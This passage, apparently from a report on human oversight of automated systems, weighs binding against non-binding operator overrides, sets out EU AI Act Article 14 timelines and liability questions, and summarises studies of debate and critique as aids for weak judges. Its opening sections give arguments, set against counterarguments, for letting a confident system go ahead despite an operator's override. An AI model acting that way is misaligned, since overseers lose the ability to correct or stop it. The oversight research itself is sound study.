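An override is *binding* if the system always carries it out, and *non-binding* if the system can go ahead with its own choice. In the later column of the takeover table, a binding override stops 9 mistakes and blocks 200 good actions, so it is worth having if a mistake is more than about 22 times as bad as a blocked good action (200 ÷ 9). A warehouse robot putting a parcel in the wrong bin is probably below that threshold, while a car hitting a pedestrian is far above it.

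One argument for non-binding overrides is the 200 blocked actions. If a system has passed a fair test against its operators, every needless override brings back the mistakes the system was meant to remove. In an emergency, the person may also be too slow to act or unconscious, as can happen to pilots whose aircraft pull up automatically.

Supporters of binding overrides can reply that the 10 mistakes are only an estimate. Tests usually miss the rarest and worst failures, and a fault in the system's objective can make it confident in a bad choice, as in the off-switch examples. A system that ignores overrides when it is confident would then ignore them just when they are needed. Its errors can also be correlated, since every car in a fleet that runs the same software may make the same mistake on the same road, while human drivers' mistakes vary.

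Several arrangements fall between binding and non-binding overrides by an operator. In one, the only order the system must obey is an order to stop. This works for a robot arm, which can usually stop safely, but works badly for a car in the middle of a motorway. In another, the system needs a person's agreement only for actions that can't be undone. A warehouse robot could pack a parcel without asking, since the parcel can be repacked, but would wait for agreement before crushing a box for recycling. This reduces the harm from mistakes that get through, as long as someone notices them in time.

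The system could also explain its choice and ask the operator to confirm an override before obeying it. Suppose the operator then withdraws 150 of the 200 needless overrides and one of the nine justified ones. Allowing overrides is then worthwhile if a mistake does more than about 6 times as much harm as a needless override. But the mammogram experiment suggests that people may give in too easily. If the operator withdrew four of the nine justified overrides, half of the car's ten mistakes would go uncorrected.

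Logging disagreements for later review leaves the operator in charge but makes better use of the evidence. Reviewers can use the kind of log that Gao and colleagues recommend for takeovers to decide which overrides were justified, and engineers can then train the system on those alone. A contributor to a European Commission forum argues in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* that such a record should also let reviewers judge whether the person had a real chance to intervene.

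Pooled records can also reveal faults that no single overseer can see. Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis-warning model before anyone had tested it independently. According to Sánchez, a check of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Each doctor had seen only one alert at a time. But these reviews happen after the harm, so they work better for frequent small errors than for rare disasters.

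None of these arrangements maintains the operator's own skill. To keep that skill, people have to do part of the work unaided, as airline pilots do when they fly by hand. Sánchez proposes that hospitals measure doctors' unaided skill and how often they override the system, but says both measures still need testing.

### What European law requires

In the European Commission's text, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires more than a stop button. The provider, which develops the system, must build oversight measures into it, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or both. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. Their power to overrule it, described earlier, applies "in any particular situation".

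Article 14 leans towards binding overrides, because its wording is hard to reconcile with a high-risk system that refuses an override when it trusts its own judgement more. But the duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article doesn't require a person to approve each decision. The stop must also bring the system to a halt in a safe state, which seems to allow a machine to finish a manoeuvre first. Road vehicles come under separate EU approval rules, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them directly.

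Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply to anything yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards and national authorities were late. The amended *Article 113* and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) give the new dates for high-risk systems, and Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) covers the newest prohibitions.

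| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring and manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Documentation and copyright duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Article 14, for uses such as hiring, credit and border control | 2 December 2027 |
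| Article 14, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A treatment rule like the one for vasopressin would probably count as a medical device and fall under the last date. The duty on organisations to choose competent overseers is also postponed. Employers must already take measures to help staff learn about AI, which is a softer duty than the original Act's requirement to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge.

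Systems already on the market when the EU AI Act's high-risk rules take effect are covered only if their design later changes significantly. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, says that a hiring system launched before December 2027, for example, might stay outside the Act indefinitely. It is unclear whether retraining such a system on its operators' corrections would count as a significant change.

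Article 14 doesn't settle who is liable when something goes wrong. Sánchez writes that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. The body that handles negligence claims for the National Health Service in England has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. Doctors are advised to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation.

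In all these cases the doctor made the final decision. If a machine overrules its operator, the operator can argue that they couldn't have prevented the result. A claim would then more naturally be made against the manufacturer, for a defective product, or against the organisation that gave the machine this authority. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale when they assess whether it is defective. Letting the operator overrule the machine keeps more of the responsibility with the operator, including one who is too out of practice to do it well.

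### Help for judges who can't follow the work

A reviewer has more time than a safety driver, but time doesn't help if the work is too difficult to judge. So researchers have tried using AI to help reviewers.

The simplest kind of help is a critique. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this by having a strong model solve programming problems and visual puzzles while a weaker model judged whether each answer was right. In some runs, the strong model only argued for its own answer, while in others a critic could also agree or disagree with it. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often, which matters for training because an accepted wrong answer earns a reward.

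The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. The study covered only five pairings, so these conditions are a hypothesis. The tasks also had checkable answers, so the study can't show whether critiques help when nobody can check the answer.

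In a *debate*, two copies of a strong model defend opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people and ten little-known topics in science and technology. By design, about half the people in each group started with a false belief about the topic. People chose between two statements, read a short debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Among people who instead questioned a single AI adviser assigned to argue for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

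These gains are modest, since guessing would score 50 per cent. The two groups' final scores differ by about 9 points, with an interval of about −6 to 24 by the formula from the warehouse test. Pooling several people's answers, with more weight for confident ones, did better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. Debate helped some AI judges and hurt others. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, a drop that could be chance.

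Jain and colleagues also tried a one-round version of debate, showing their fact-checkers one AI argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't. The fact-checkers did no better than people with no help. *Confirmation bias* (2025) likewise found it difficult to help people who know that an AI is usually, but not always, right. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, it is too early to rank debate against alternatives such as scoring each step of the work, at least for AI agents in everyday use.

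Dividing the work between people and AI has produced clearer gains. Jain and colleagues tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker rated 87.7 per cent of them correctly, compared with 75.1 per cent for individual people and 80.6 per cent for majorities of people. The researchers ran the fact-checker many times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. People then rated the 280 sentences on which its confidence was lowest. Majorities of people were right on 71.3 per cent of these and the AI on 60.5 per cent, so using the majority ratings there raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

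Accuracy rose again, to 91.3 per cent, when people could see the web pages and quotations the AI had found but not its reasoning or its verdict. This was the only form of help that made people more accurate when the AI was right without making them less accurate when it was wrong.

Working backwards from these percentages gives the approximate number of mistakes.

| Sentences | Mistakes by the AI alone | Mistakes after people with evidence help |
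|---|---|---|
| 1,638 on which the AI was more confident | 125 | 125 |
| 280 on which it was least confident | 111 | 43 |

Having humans review only the answers the AI was unsure about removed about 60 per cent of the mistakes among those answers and none of the others. Even perfect human judges would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5 per cent, because nobody looked at the confident mistakes. A reviewer who also checked a random sample of confident answers would find some of them.

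Jain and colleagues retested people from the same pool after they had more practice. Individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent across all sentences. On the difficult sentences, the web evidence no longer helped, and people who saw the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence were less accurate than people who worked alone.
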